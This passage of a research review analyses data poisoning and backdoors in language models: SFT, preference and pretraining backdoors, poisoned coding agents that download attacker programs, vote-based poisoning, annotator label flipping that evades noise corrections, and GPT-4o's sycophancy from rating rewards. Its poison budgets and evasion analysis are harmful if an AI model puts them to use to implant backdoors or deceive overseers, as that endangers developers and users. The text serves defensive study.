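The linear calculation for preference pairs offers an explanation. In that calculation, the amount of clean data makes no difference when none of it opposes the attack, and a backdoor is close to this case. The fine-tuning experiment by Souly and colleagues fits particularly well, because the clean data they added were harmless instructions, and the number of refusals of harmful requests always equalled the number of poisoned examples. A hundredfold increase in clean data therefore added almost nothing that contradicted the attack.

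Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*. They consider a linear classifier and an attacker who adds a single example, which points in the direction of the trigger and has length *r*. The attack succeeds with high probability if

$$r>\tfrac12\Big(n\tau R+\sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2+4/C}\Big)$$

where *n* is the number of clean examples, *R* bounds their length and *C* is the weight of the training loss relative to the penalty. The overlap τ bounds the cosine between the trigger's direction and any clean example. If there is no overlap, the condition becomes *r* > 1/√*C*, and *n* disappears. With *R* = *C* = 1 and an overlap of just 0.01, the required length is about 10 for 1,000 clean examples and about 1,000 for 100,000.

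This length is sufficient but not necessary, and much weaker poison worked in the tests on real data. The theorem therefore shows that a lack of overlap can make the amount of clean data irrelevant, but it doesn't show that the amount must matter when there is overlap. An attacker also can't make a single document in a language model's training data arbitrarily strong, and so has to use many.

The training procedure also affects how much clean data dilutes the poison. Developers usually train on small batches of fixed size, so on each pass through the data, a poisoned example contributes to one update with roughly the same weight, however many clean examples there are. If every update instead averages over the whole dataset, doubling the clean data roughly halves the weight of each poisoned example.

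In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) saw this difference when they doubled the clean data and kept the poison the same. The attack success rate was 0% when each update used the whole dataset, but as high as 71% in some runs with small batches. The linear calculation gives each example a fixed weight because it adds up the losses instead of averaging them.

Researchers could test the explanation by putting the trigger, followed by normal text, into a fixed share of the clean documents. The number of poisoned documents needed should then grow with the dataset, and the explanation would be wrong if it did not. None of the experiments described here includes this test. The explanation would also be wrong if the number grew substantially with the dataset when the clean data contained neither the trigger nor anything that contradicted the behaviour.

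A linear model with a separate feature for the trigger does not fully explain backdoor poisoning. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 harmless examples afterwards brought the attack success rate close to zero. In the linear model, those examples would not have changed the trigger's weight. The features of a neural network overlap, so unrelated training gradually weakens the backdoor. Poison spread through the whole dataset can probably restore it as training continues.

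Clean data had a different effect in the credential experiment, where it confined the malicious call to requests with the trigger. Each clean conversation matched a poisoned one except for the date and the malicious call. When there were at least as many clean as poisoned examples, 31 of the 36 backdoors that took hold fired on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, only 7 of 27 were this selective. Whether the model learned the behaviour depended on the number of poisoned examples.

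Every clean document counteracts an attack meant to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that such attacks raise perplexity on clean text roughly as a power of the poisoned share. However, they compared models with equal token budgets, so a larger share also meant more poisoned text in total.

### Small amounts of poison at two stages

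In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference training or both, using Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their SFT data contained 20,000 ordinary demonstrations and 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. They added a trigger to some of the harmful requests and replaced the refusals of those requests with harmful answers.

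Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, gave an attack success rate of over 90% after SFT. Without the trigger, the model still refused almost every time. DPO or PPO on unpoisoned pairs from harmless-base then removed the visible effect, reducing the success rate to near zero for all four models.

Poisoning both stages changed this. The table shows the results for DPO on the smallest model. The numbers of poisoned examples are estimates based on the assumption that the researchers used all of the roughly 42,500 pairs in harmless-base.

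| Refusals poisoned in SFT | Pairs poisoned in DPO | Poisoned examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | Up to 180 | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | About 640 | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | About 850 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | About 450 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | About 300 | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues add the two percentages and treat the sum as one budget, although the percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes. By that sum, 2% in SFT and 0.5% in DPO is a larger attack than 0.5% in SFT and 1% in DPO, yet it does worse. By number of examples, it is the smaller attack. Counting examples also strengthens the case for splitting the poison, because 450 examples across two stages did better than 640 in DPO alone.

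With PPO, neither attack worked alone. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's pairs left the success rate near zero if the SFT data were clean, and poisoning 2% of the refusals failed if the reward model was clean. Together they produced a strong backdoor in the three larger models, but not in the smallest, even when 10% of the reward model's pairs were poisoned.

This supports the idea that PPO can reinforce only what a model already does occasionally. Poisoned SFT makes the model produce harmful answers after the trigger, and the poisoned reward model then rewards them. The idea may also explain why Rando and Tramèr's backdoor worked under PPO with 5% poison, since they had used the poisoned data for SFT as well. It does not explain why the smallest model was resistant. The experiments also do not isolate the effect of the algorithm, because the researchers used a stronger KL penalty and trained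 only a small set of added weights under PPO, while they trained the whole model under DPO.

Two attackers who don't know of each other would gain much less. When the SFT and DPO poison used different triggers on Llama, answers had an average score of 1.14 from a clean reward model without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. The strong combined attacks all used the same trigger at both stages, which suggests that such attacks need a single attacker or coordination between attackers.

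Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates an SFT backdoor without eliminating it. Their two-stage experiments can't establish this, because in the successful attacks the second stage was also poisoned and could have preserved the backdoor. Their three-stage experiment is a better test. It put clean DPO between poisoned SFT and PPO with a poisoned reward model, and the later poisoning did not restore the backdoor.

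### Poisoned web text and agents

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports a backdoor that survived clean training almost intact. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. About 500,000 short documents, making up 0.1% of that text, were poison. The researchers then used SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, to turn each model into an agent that writes commands for a computer to run. The backdoor was a command that downloads and runs a program the attacker chose.

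The experiments tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place in text the agent reads. The other was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, which could appear in a user's own request.

The headline figure of about 92% is the share of roughly 1,000 prompts for which at least one of 32 sampled responses contained the attacker's command. The table also gives the share of individual responses that contained it. All figures are averages of three training runs, measured after the last stage.

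| Parameters | File path, any of 32 | File path, each response | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, each response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 responses succeeds makes sense for an agent that will meet the trigger many times, since the attacker may need only one success. The risk in a single encounter is the lower per-response rate, about half for the largest model with a file path. For the rare string, the successes were concentrated on a few prompts. If every prompt had been equally susceptible, a rate of 1.8% per response would have produced at least one success on 44% of the prompts, but only 10.5% had one.

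Models trained on clean data never wrote the command. After post-training, the poisoned models wrote it in at most 0.06% of responses to prompts without the trigger, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

Models of all three sizes were trained on the same amount of clean and poisoned text, so the differences in the table come from model size. The averages rise steeply, but individual runs varied widely. With file paths, the three runs at 1.7 billion parameters ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, and those at 4 billion from 87.9% to 96.7%.

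An additional run does not fit the trend. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion tokens that included 50,000 poisoned documents, responded to the rare string on 20.8% of prompts. That rate is higher than for either the 4-billion model or the other 1.7-billion models with ten times as much poison. With only three small model sizes and this much variation, the results are weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

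The experiments also show that 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor. With 250, no model wrote the command after post-training. With 2,500, the 4-billion-parameter model wrote it for 1.4% of prompts with the rare string and in 0.07% of responses.

The most effective poison was ordinary prose that presented the link between trigger and command as a fact, without any demonstrations. Poison in the form of sample conversations, in which an assistant gave the command, succeeded on only 3.2% of file-path prompts at 4 billion parameters. In teaching theory, the cloner learns only from actions it has seen, but a language model can also act on a statement about what to do. A lower bound on the number of demonstrations therefore does not limit an attacker who can use prose instead.

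### Why clean training removed one backdoor and not the other

| | Backdoor that disappeared | Backdoor that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the poison | SFT | Pretraining |
| Amount | Up to 180 demonstrations | About 500,000 documents |
| Behaviour | Helping with harmful requests | Running the attacker's command |
| Clean training afterwards | DPO or PPO on pairs about harmful requests | About 144,000 demonstrations, 9,369 safety pairs and 200 command tasks |
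| Measure | Answers to 250 prompts | Any of 32 responses to each of about 1,000 prompts |

The measure explains little of the difference for file paths, since half of the individual responses still contained the command. It matters more for the rare string. A rate of 1.8% would be four or five answers in a test with 250 prompts, which might well look near zero on a chart. The SFT backdoor could also have persisted at a low rate that the smaller test missed. If 0.5% of the model's answers were still harmful, about 15% of prompts would produce at least one harmful answer in 32 tries.

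A more important difference between the behaviours is that clean preference training on harmless-base directly contradicted the SFT backdoor, whereas little of the agent's clean training contradicted a rule about what to run when a certain path appears. Most of that training taught the agent to write correct commands and answer ordinary questions, and its safety pairs came from conversations.

A 2024 pretraining experiment by Yiming Zhang and colleagues supports this explanation, because it varied the behaviour while keeping the training stage and the amount of poison fixed. According to the summary in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), poisoning 0.1% of the data produced three behaviours that survived clean SFT and DPO: writing gibberish, repeating false beliefs and revealing prompts. Compliance with harmful requests, the behaviour that safety training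 opposes, persisted less.

Souly and colleagues also found that a small number of directly opposing examples greatly weakened a poisoning attack. They took versions of GPT-3.5-turbo that switched to German after a trigger and trained them further on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%, even though they did not need to contain the trigger.

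Opposition can't be the whole explanation, since 100,000 harmless examples also erased the backdoor that Souly and colleagues had placed at the start of fine-tuning. The strength of the backdoor probably matters too, and half a million documents spread over an entire pretraining run can affect a model much more strongly than 90 demonstrations. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) links survival to both factors. In its experiments on programming agents, clean SFT greatly reduced attack success, but later reinforcement learning could preserve the remaining backdoor and sometimes strengthened it. Backdoors lasted longer through SFT when they were strong at first and when clean training changed the model's weights in a direction compatible with the backdoor. The analysis covers only small changes to the weights, so it doesn't predict the outcome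 of a full training run.

The most likely interpretation is that the SFT backdoor was both weaker and more directly opposed. Separating these two effects would require an experiment that plants the same behaviour at each stage, using several amounts of poisoned data, and then applies the same clean training.

### Poison chosen at random and poison chosen well

These attackers were far from the theory's optimal teacher. Sanderson and colleagues picked the examples to poison at random and deliberately left their triggers unoptimized. Souly and colleagues also sampled their poison at random. The attack on agents was designed more carefully, with poison that covered many topics and styles, but the researchers compared two designs and did not search for the smallest set of documents that would work. None of these attackers calculated how changing the poison would change the trained model, which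 Mei and Zhu's attacker does.

Muhamed and colleagues came much closer. They fixed the model, the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples, and asked which poisoned examples work best. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B about 1,500 times on small datasets with different poison, then trained a second model to predict success from the poison's text. They tested the examples it scored highest in larger runs with 900 to 1,000 clean examples.

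| Behaviour after the trigger | Poisoned examples | Random sets, average success | Chosen set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 9 | 20% | 80% |
| Writing a destructive command | 9 | 29% | 69% |
| Agreeing to harmful requests | 5 | 34% | 58% |

The value of an example depended on the others in the set. In a smaller version of the refusal task, a set built up one example at a time succeeded 0% of the time with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. Four copies of the best single example did not work. Repeating an example also adds nothing in classical teaching, but it does help against the linear loss-minimising learners.

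The search still falls short of optimal teaching because it looks for the highest success with a given number of examples, not the fewest examples that guarantee success, and it can't rule out a better set. The attacker must also be able to repeat the victim's fine-tuning many times on similar data. Sets chosen for Llama-3 8B beat random ones on only six of nine other models for two of the behaviours, and on four of nine for the destructive command.

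Experiments with random poison are therefore a poor guide to the worst case in fine-tuning, where a well-informed attacker may need fewer examples. The gap is harder to estimate for pretraining, because repeating a run of 260 billion tokens 1,500 times would take too much compute, and none of these studies tests whether documents chosen in small pretraining runs remain the best choice in large ones.

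## Evidence from systems in use

The attackers in the experiments had an easier task than most real attackers. Many could read the training data or retrain copies of the victim's model, while someone who wants to influence a commercial system usually sees only its answers. The evidence outside the laboratory includes attacks, accidents and demonstrations staged by security researchers. These demonstrations can show that an attack works, but not that real attackers have used it.

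### Users' messages and ratings

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for young Americans, on Twitter and expected it to improve by interacting with people. Microsoft had prepared with filters, user studies and stress tests, but Tay soon began posting offensive messages. In a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" during Tay's first 24 hours, but it did not explain how the attack worked. According to PCWorld, many people believed that users had asked Tay to repeat phrases and that Tay had then learned them.

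The attack on Tay was real, and the attackers could adapt because they saw its replies immediately. It is weaker evidence of data poisoning because a chatbot can repeat an insult on request without learning anything. The evidence of damage is also limited to Tay's posts, rather than a measurement of what training had changed.

Later chatbots mostly do not learn from each message as it arrives, but some developers train on users' ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) staged an attack by a user who can only write prompts and vote answers up or down. The user must get the model to produce a false claim before they can reward it, so their prompt told the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one. GPT-5 gave the false statement 43% of the time and Qwen 2.5-7B 47%.

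A simplified calculation shows why a rate near one half suits the attacker. Suppose the model has only two possible answers and gives the false one with probability *p*. An upvote for the false answer pushes the model towards it in proportion to 1 − *p*, because a model that already favours an answer has less to learn from seeing it rewarded. The attacker gets the chance to cast that vote a fraction *p* of the time, so the average push per prompt is

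$$p\,(1-p)$$

Downvotes for the true answer add the same amount. The product is greatest at *p* = ½ and about 25 times smaller at *p* = 1%. But other users will never type such a prompt, so the attack works only if its effect carries over to ordinary questions.

To test this, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 rated examples, 10% of them poisoned and the rest from a public preference dataset. They used KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single upvotes and downvotes instead of pairs. The table shows how often the trained model picked the false or insecure option out of two, and how often it produced such content unprompted. In the first row, the researchers put the poisoned examples directly into the training data. In the others, the attacker could only prompt and vote.

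| Attack | Choice of two options | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional animal, examples inserted directly | 97% | 93% |
| Fictional animal, votes | 51% | No visible effect |
| Fictional animal, votes on prompts that also contain the question | 65% | No visible effect |
| Fake financial news, votes | 80.7% | No visible effect |
| Insecure code, votes | 53% | 60% |

Before the attack, the model chose the false claim about the animal 5% of the time and the fake news 34% of the time. Its score on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed after the attack, so that test would not have revealed it.

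A model that picked at random would choose the false option half the time, so the rise from 5% to 51% means that the model stopped favouring the true option, not that it began to favour the false one. Open-ended answers are a better guide to what users would see, and there the effect on false facts was much weaker. Even when the researchers poisoned 5,000 of 10,000 examples, the false claims appeared in only 16% of these answers. Insecure code was easier to produce, perhaps because the model could already write it and the poisoning only had to make it do so more often.

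Hillel and colleagues describe the effect under DPO as comparable, but their figures of 11% for the choice between two options and 5% for open-ended answers do not support this.

The amount of clean data again made little difference. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the fake news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary feedback does not counteract the poisoned examples because it is about other topics. That would be the unopposed case in the linear theory. One person could cast 100 or 200 votes in a few hours. A limit of 200 examples per account, like the one Ouyang and colleagues placed on prompts, would have let through all the poisoned examples in the main experiment, but not all of the 5,000 behind the 16% result.

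The researchers simulated the votes and trained the model themselves. A real user would not know how the developer uses the votes and would have to wait for the next version of the model to see any effect.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has used ratings from ordinary users to train a commercial model. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said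 it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

This was an accident with no attacker. The trained model had changed obviously enough that OpenAI withdrew it, but nobody has published a measurement of how much of the change came from the ratings. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says changes to memory and the use of fresher data may also have contributed.

Collecting more ratings would not have solved the problem. Averaging removes errors that differ between users, but not a preference they share. Suppose users prefer an agreeable answer to a frank one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gives the agreeable answer a reward advantage of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Increasing the number of comparisons from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error of the 60% from about 5 percentage points to about half a point, which only makes the estimate of a preference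 the developer does not want more precise.

OpenAI's tests also missed the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Their approval was a poor check, because the training had rewarded the model for user approval. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy and launched the update anyway.

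The episode makes a deliberate attack of the same kind more plausible but does not show that one would succeed. Attackers who wanted to change the model's general manner would have to compete with everyone else's ratings. On a subject that few users ask about, few other ratings would counter theirs. But OpenAI combined the ratings with other reward signals in reinforcement learning, while Hillel and colleagues trained directly on the votes, so their percentages do not apply to ChatGPT.

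### Poisoned datasets and altered models

Developers of coding agents often build on other people's datasets and checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's parameters. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a November report from Microsoft's security researchers and AI Red Team, discusses how poisoned versions of either can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's computer. Explaining how such an attack can work does not by itself show that one has happened. The report does identify a group of people whom a single harmful behavior in a model could seriously harm, because coding agents run commands as well as writing text.

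An attacker who publishes a dataset has to guess how its users will train on it, whereas one who publishes a checkpoint has already done the training, and so could choose all the fine-tuning data and test the result before release. The second attacker resembles the teacher in the classical theory, who knows the learner and has no clean data to overcome. Some developers train agents on records of other agents using websites and software tools, so an attacker who controls one of those websites can also affect the training data without access to the dataset.

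The security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear tested the checkpoint route in July 2026. She poisoned an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, in about an hour for less than $100, as Priyadarshini (2026) reports in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. According to Antipov (2026), in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта*, she first taught a model a different coding style, which it kept using even when told to switch back. She then used ten training examples to make it regularly write code with a vulnerability that could allow remote code execution. The behaviour also appeared with new requests and in unfamiliar subject areas, and larger models were easier to change than small ones.

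This staged demonstration had an observed effect on a trained model, but Antipov gives no success rate. Ten examples is fewer than Souly and colleagues needed in fine-tuning and close to the number Muhamed and colleagues used in some of their attacks, but the comparison is loose because Paxton-Fear controlled the training. Her result shows that altering a model takes few resources, but it does not show that ten examples hidden in someone else's dataset would be enough.

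AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a similar demonstration on five open-weight models. The researcher fine-tuned them to repair security flaws correctly in any code, but also to insert a harmless extra line when the code came from one project. Training on similar projects without the extra line confined the behaviour to that project, as matched clean examples did in the credential experiment by Pallakonda and colleagues. The trigger was the context, not a secret word, so a search for strange strings would not have found it.

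An attacker still has to persuade people to use the altered model, which may not be difficult. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face has more than 9,000 models with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Many people therefore run models altered by strangers, although this does not show that any of these models contains a backdoor.

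### Campaigns to spoil training data

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (August 2026) describes a growing online movement that hopes to make future models less useful by feeding them misleading or corrupted material, partly as a protest. Anyone can publish a web page, so participants can try this. But they know much less about the learner than an experimenter does, including whether a developer's filters will keep their pages.

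These campaigns are evidence of hostile intent, but none of the works cited here measures their effect on a trained model. The theory gives some reason to expect a small effect. In controlled pretraining experiments, 250 documents were enough to create a simple backdoor, but they all taught the same response to the same trigger. People who publish assorted false statements to make a model generally worse have to outweigh all the accurate text on the same subjects. To make up 0.1% of a training set of 10 trillion tokens, they would need 10 billion tokens, or 10 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, and these would have to get past the developer's filters. Obscure subjects have far less accurate text to outweigh, so such campaigns could cause errors on those subjects long before they made a model useless.

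### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

None of the works cited here reports a confirmed case of annotators poisoning the preference data of a commercial model. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the public would be to learn of such an attack. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that one has happened. If the public would have had a 10% chance of learning of it, the lack of reports should lower the observer's estimate only to about 18%. If the public would have had a 90% chance, the estimate should fall to about 2%.

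The lower rate of disclosure seems more realistic. Banerjee, who writes about AI policy, points out that the most successful sabotage goes unreported, since victims are reluctant to publicise it and attackers have no reason to. A backdoor also stays dormant until its trigger appears, which is one reason Microsoft considers poisoned models hard to detect.

Even a developer who catches a malicious annotator may not recognise the attack. Suppose 40 annotators share the work equally and one of them wants to corrupt 0.5% of all pairs, the smallest share that Rando and Tramèr tested on their reward model. This annotator would have to reverse 20% of their own labels. If honest annotators agree with each other 73% of the time, as in the project by Ouyang and colleagues, and the reversed pairs are a random selection, this annotator would agree with the others about 64% of the time. The developer could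 detect that drop with roughly 100 pairs that a second person had labelled. But a careless annotator who guessed on 40% of the pairs would have the same agreement rate. The developer would probably dismiss either one for poor work, and nobody would record an attack.

The lack of reports is better evidence against crude attacks. If annotators had made a popular model insult its users or promote one company in every answer, the public would probably have noticed the behaviour, as it did with Tay, even if nobody traced the cause.

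## Defences that assume a helpful or careless teacher

A developer who can't tell a malicious annotator from a careless one still has to decide how far to trust the labels. Most methods for learning from people settle this in advance by assuming that the teacher is trying to help, or makes honest mistakes at random. Other methods assume the training data are correct and guard only against later problems. Some of these methods do worse than ordinary training when their assumptions are false.

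### Learners that trust the choice of examples

An ordinary learner treats its examples as a random sample, but people learning from a teacher consider why the teacher chose them. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, model teaching as two inferences that depend on each other. The teacher picks the examples most likely to lead the learner to the right concept, and the learner infers which concept would have made a helpful teacher pick those examples.

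Suppose a teacher of the threshold rule on the integers from 1 to 1,000 may show only one positive example. The teacher shows 500. An ordinary learner can rule out thresholds above 500 but has no reason to prefer any of the 500 that remain. A trusting learner reasons that a helpful teacher with a threshold of 300 would have shown 300, so it concludes that the threshold is exactly 500.

A liar can exploit the same inference. If the true threshold is 500, the liar shows 700, correctly labelled positive. The trusting learner adopts 700 as its threshold and mislabels the 200 numbers from 500 to 699. The ordinary learner would still have 500 among its candidates. Checking the labels would not catch this attack, because the only label is correct.

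Human teachers convey useful information through their choice of examples. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) studied people who taught regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, by giving strings that did or did not match. Their helpful examples came in clusters, and a learner that expects these clusters can learn much faster.

### When the teacher is not trying to teach

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens when the learner is wrong about the teacher. In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and must learn from one demonstration whether it may also walk on the grass. A *literal* human only wants to reach the goal, so they take either route with equal probability if grass is allowed. A *pedagogic* human wants the robot to learn, so they favour the grass if it is allowed.

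Suppose a robot gives grass a 50% chance of being allowed, then sees a human walk on the pavement. A literal human takes the pavement half the time if grass is allowed and always if it is forbidden, so a robot that assumes a literal human lowers the probability to one third. In Milli and Dragan's basic model, a pedagogic human chooses each route in proportion to the probability that this robot would then give to the truth. If grass is allowed, that probability is 1 for the grass route and one third for the pavement route, so the human takes the pavement a quarter of the time. A robot that expects this behaviour lowers the probability that grass is allowed to one fifth. Another round of the same reasoning gives one seventh, and further rounds bring it towards zero. If the human is in fact literal, the probability should have stayed at one third, and the extra confidence is unjustified.

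Milli and Dragan prove that this mistake is never better than the opposite one. Let *V* be the payoff that the human and robot share. Its first subscript gives the type of human and its second the type of robot, with P for pedagogic and L for literal. Then

$$V_{PP}\ge V_{PL}\ge V_{LL}\ge V_{LP}$$

The first and last inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to the human it expects. The middle one holds because the pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does. The proof assumes that the human and the robot share a payoff, so it doesn't limit the damage a malicious teacher can do, since that teacher gains when the robot loses.

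They also tested both robots on demonstrations that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people. Participants crossed small grids with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the participant two points, and the robot had to identify which of the eight possible combinations applied. Some participants earned points only for their own route, while others knew that another person would learn from it. The pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Even with people who were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot did no better than the literal one.

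One reason is that people differ in how they teach. Only 70% of the participants in the teaching group were better described by the pedagogic model than by the literal one. In simulations with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This is only part of the explanation, since at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one. Giving the robot a more accurate model of this mixture did not help.

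### Correcting for random mistakes

Models of careless teachers often assume Boltzmann choice, in which a person picks an option with probability proportional to e<sup>r/τ</sup>. Here *r* is the option's reward, and the temperature τ sets how erratic the person is. Mistakes that lose a lot of reward are then rarer than mistakes that lose little. The Bradley–Terry model is the case with two options and a temperature of 1.

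A Boltzmann model of careless annotators assumes that they choose the better of two answers more than half the time. If they pick the worse answer in 30 of 40 similar comparisons, the learner estimates the better answer's reward advantage as τ log(10/30), or −1.1τ, where a higher temperature τ means more erratic annotators. This estimate is negative at every temperature, so the learner ranks the worse answer higher however erratic it assumes the annotators are.

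Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, consider mistakes that have nothing to do with the content. Every label has the same probability ε, below one half, of having been flipped. If $\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)$ is the DPO loss when the label marks $y_w$ as better, their corrected loss is

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_\varepsilon=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

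This correction subtracts a share of the loss for the reversed label. Averaged over random flips, the terms for the wrong label cancel, and the true label's loss is multiplied by (1 − ε)² − ε², which equals 1 − 2ε. Dividing by 1 − 2ε therefore gives, on average, the same loss as clean labels.

For log-linear policies with *d* parameters, trained on *n* pairs that cover the features well, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the parameters is at most of the order of

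$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The bound implies that the method, called rDPO, needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels. This factor is 1.6 if 10% of the labels are wrong and 25 if 40% are.

The correction worked well on the random label flips it assumes. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 preference pairs with 40% of the labels flipped at random. After 1,000 steps, the average review score was 0.88 with DPO and 0.99 with rDPO, the same as with DPO on clean labels. Applying the correction to a reward model raised the score after PPO from 0.78 to 0.94.

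However, the correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the weight of every pair in the update, including the flipped ones. For a pair the model already ranks correctly with a reward difference of 2, assuming a flip rate ε of 30% raises the weight from 0.12 to 0.87 if the label is true and from 0.88 to 1.63 if it is flipped. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO moves further than DPO in the wrong direction on a flipped pair, and they rely on true labels being more common than flipped ones.

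The developer also has to supply ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise at 5% to 20%. Ouyang and colleagues reported 73% agreement between annotators, which implies an error rate of about 16% if each annotator makes independent random errors at the same rate.

### Thirty flips on one topic

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 preference pairs, 40 of them on one topic, and an attacker flips the labels on 30 of those 40. All the other labels are right. The overall flip rate is 3%, but only 25% of the topic's labels are right.

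If a share *q* of a topic's labels favour the better answer, correcting for a flip rate of ε changes the share that the learner tries to match to

$$\frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If 3% of labels were flipped at random, about 97% of the labels on each topic would be right, and the formula would return (0.97 − 0.03)/0.94, or 100%. On the attacked topic, where 25% of the labels are right, it returns (0.25 − 0.03)/0.94, or about 23%, so the correction leaves the topic reversed and makes it slightly worse.

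This happens because the correction multiplies the distance between *q* and one half by 1/(1 − 2ε). When ε is below one half, this enlarges the majority but never changes which side has it. If the developer knew that 75% of this topic's labels were false, the same formula would give (0.25 − 0.75)/(1 − 1.5), which is 100%. But the developer can't learn this from the labels alone, because 30 flipped labels out of 40 look the same as honest labels from people who prefer the other answer by three to one.

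Later methods do not assume a single flip rate. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the probability of a flip depend on the example, which helps only if the developer's model of where flips occur is right. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) estimates a separate reliability for each pair. The method first trains a model with ordinary DPO, then lowers the weight of labels that conflict with the trained model's preferences, and can reverse them. On the attacked topic, the first model would probably learn the preferences in the 30 false labels, so the method would lower the weight of the ten true ones. It could recover only if the model learned enough about the topic from the other 960 pairs to outweigh the flips.

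Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how well flipped labels can be detected when each pair has only one label. Even if the true rewards are known, and each label has a 50% chance of having been flipped, the best possible test is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>|d|</sup>), where *d* is the reward difference. The error rate is 12% for a difference of 2 and approaches 50% as the difference approaches zero.

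In one of their simulations, flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. Compared with DPO, rDPO reduced the relative error in the learned weights from 0.666 to 0.556, but the angle between the learned and true weights stayed at 0.59. rDPO therefore improved the estimated strength of the preferences but not their direction. Luo and colleagues' method reduced the angle only to 0.57.

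### Noise corrections against chosen flips

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* tests noise-robust methods against label flips chosen by an attacker. The learner was log-linear with 384 features and was trained on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences. The attacker flipped 30% of the labels, choosing them at random, choosing the pairs that could shift the gradient most, or choosing them jointly to steer the learner towards a target policy opposed to the one that clean training produces. The numbers below are KL divergences from the policy trained on clean labels, so lower is better.

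| Method | No flips | Random flips | Largest possible shifts | Flips towards a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO, given the true flip rate | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

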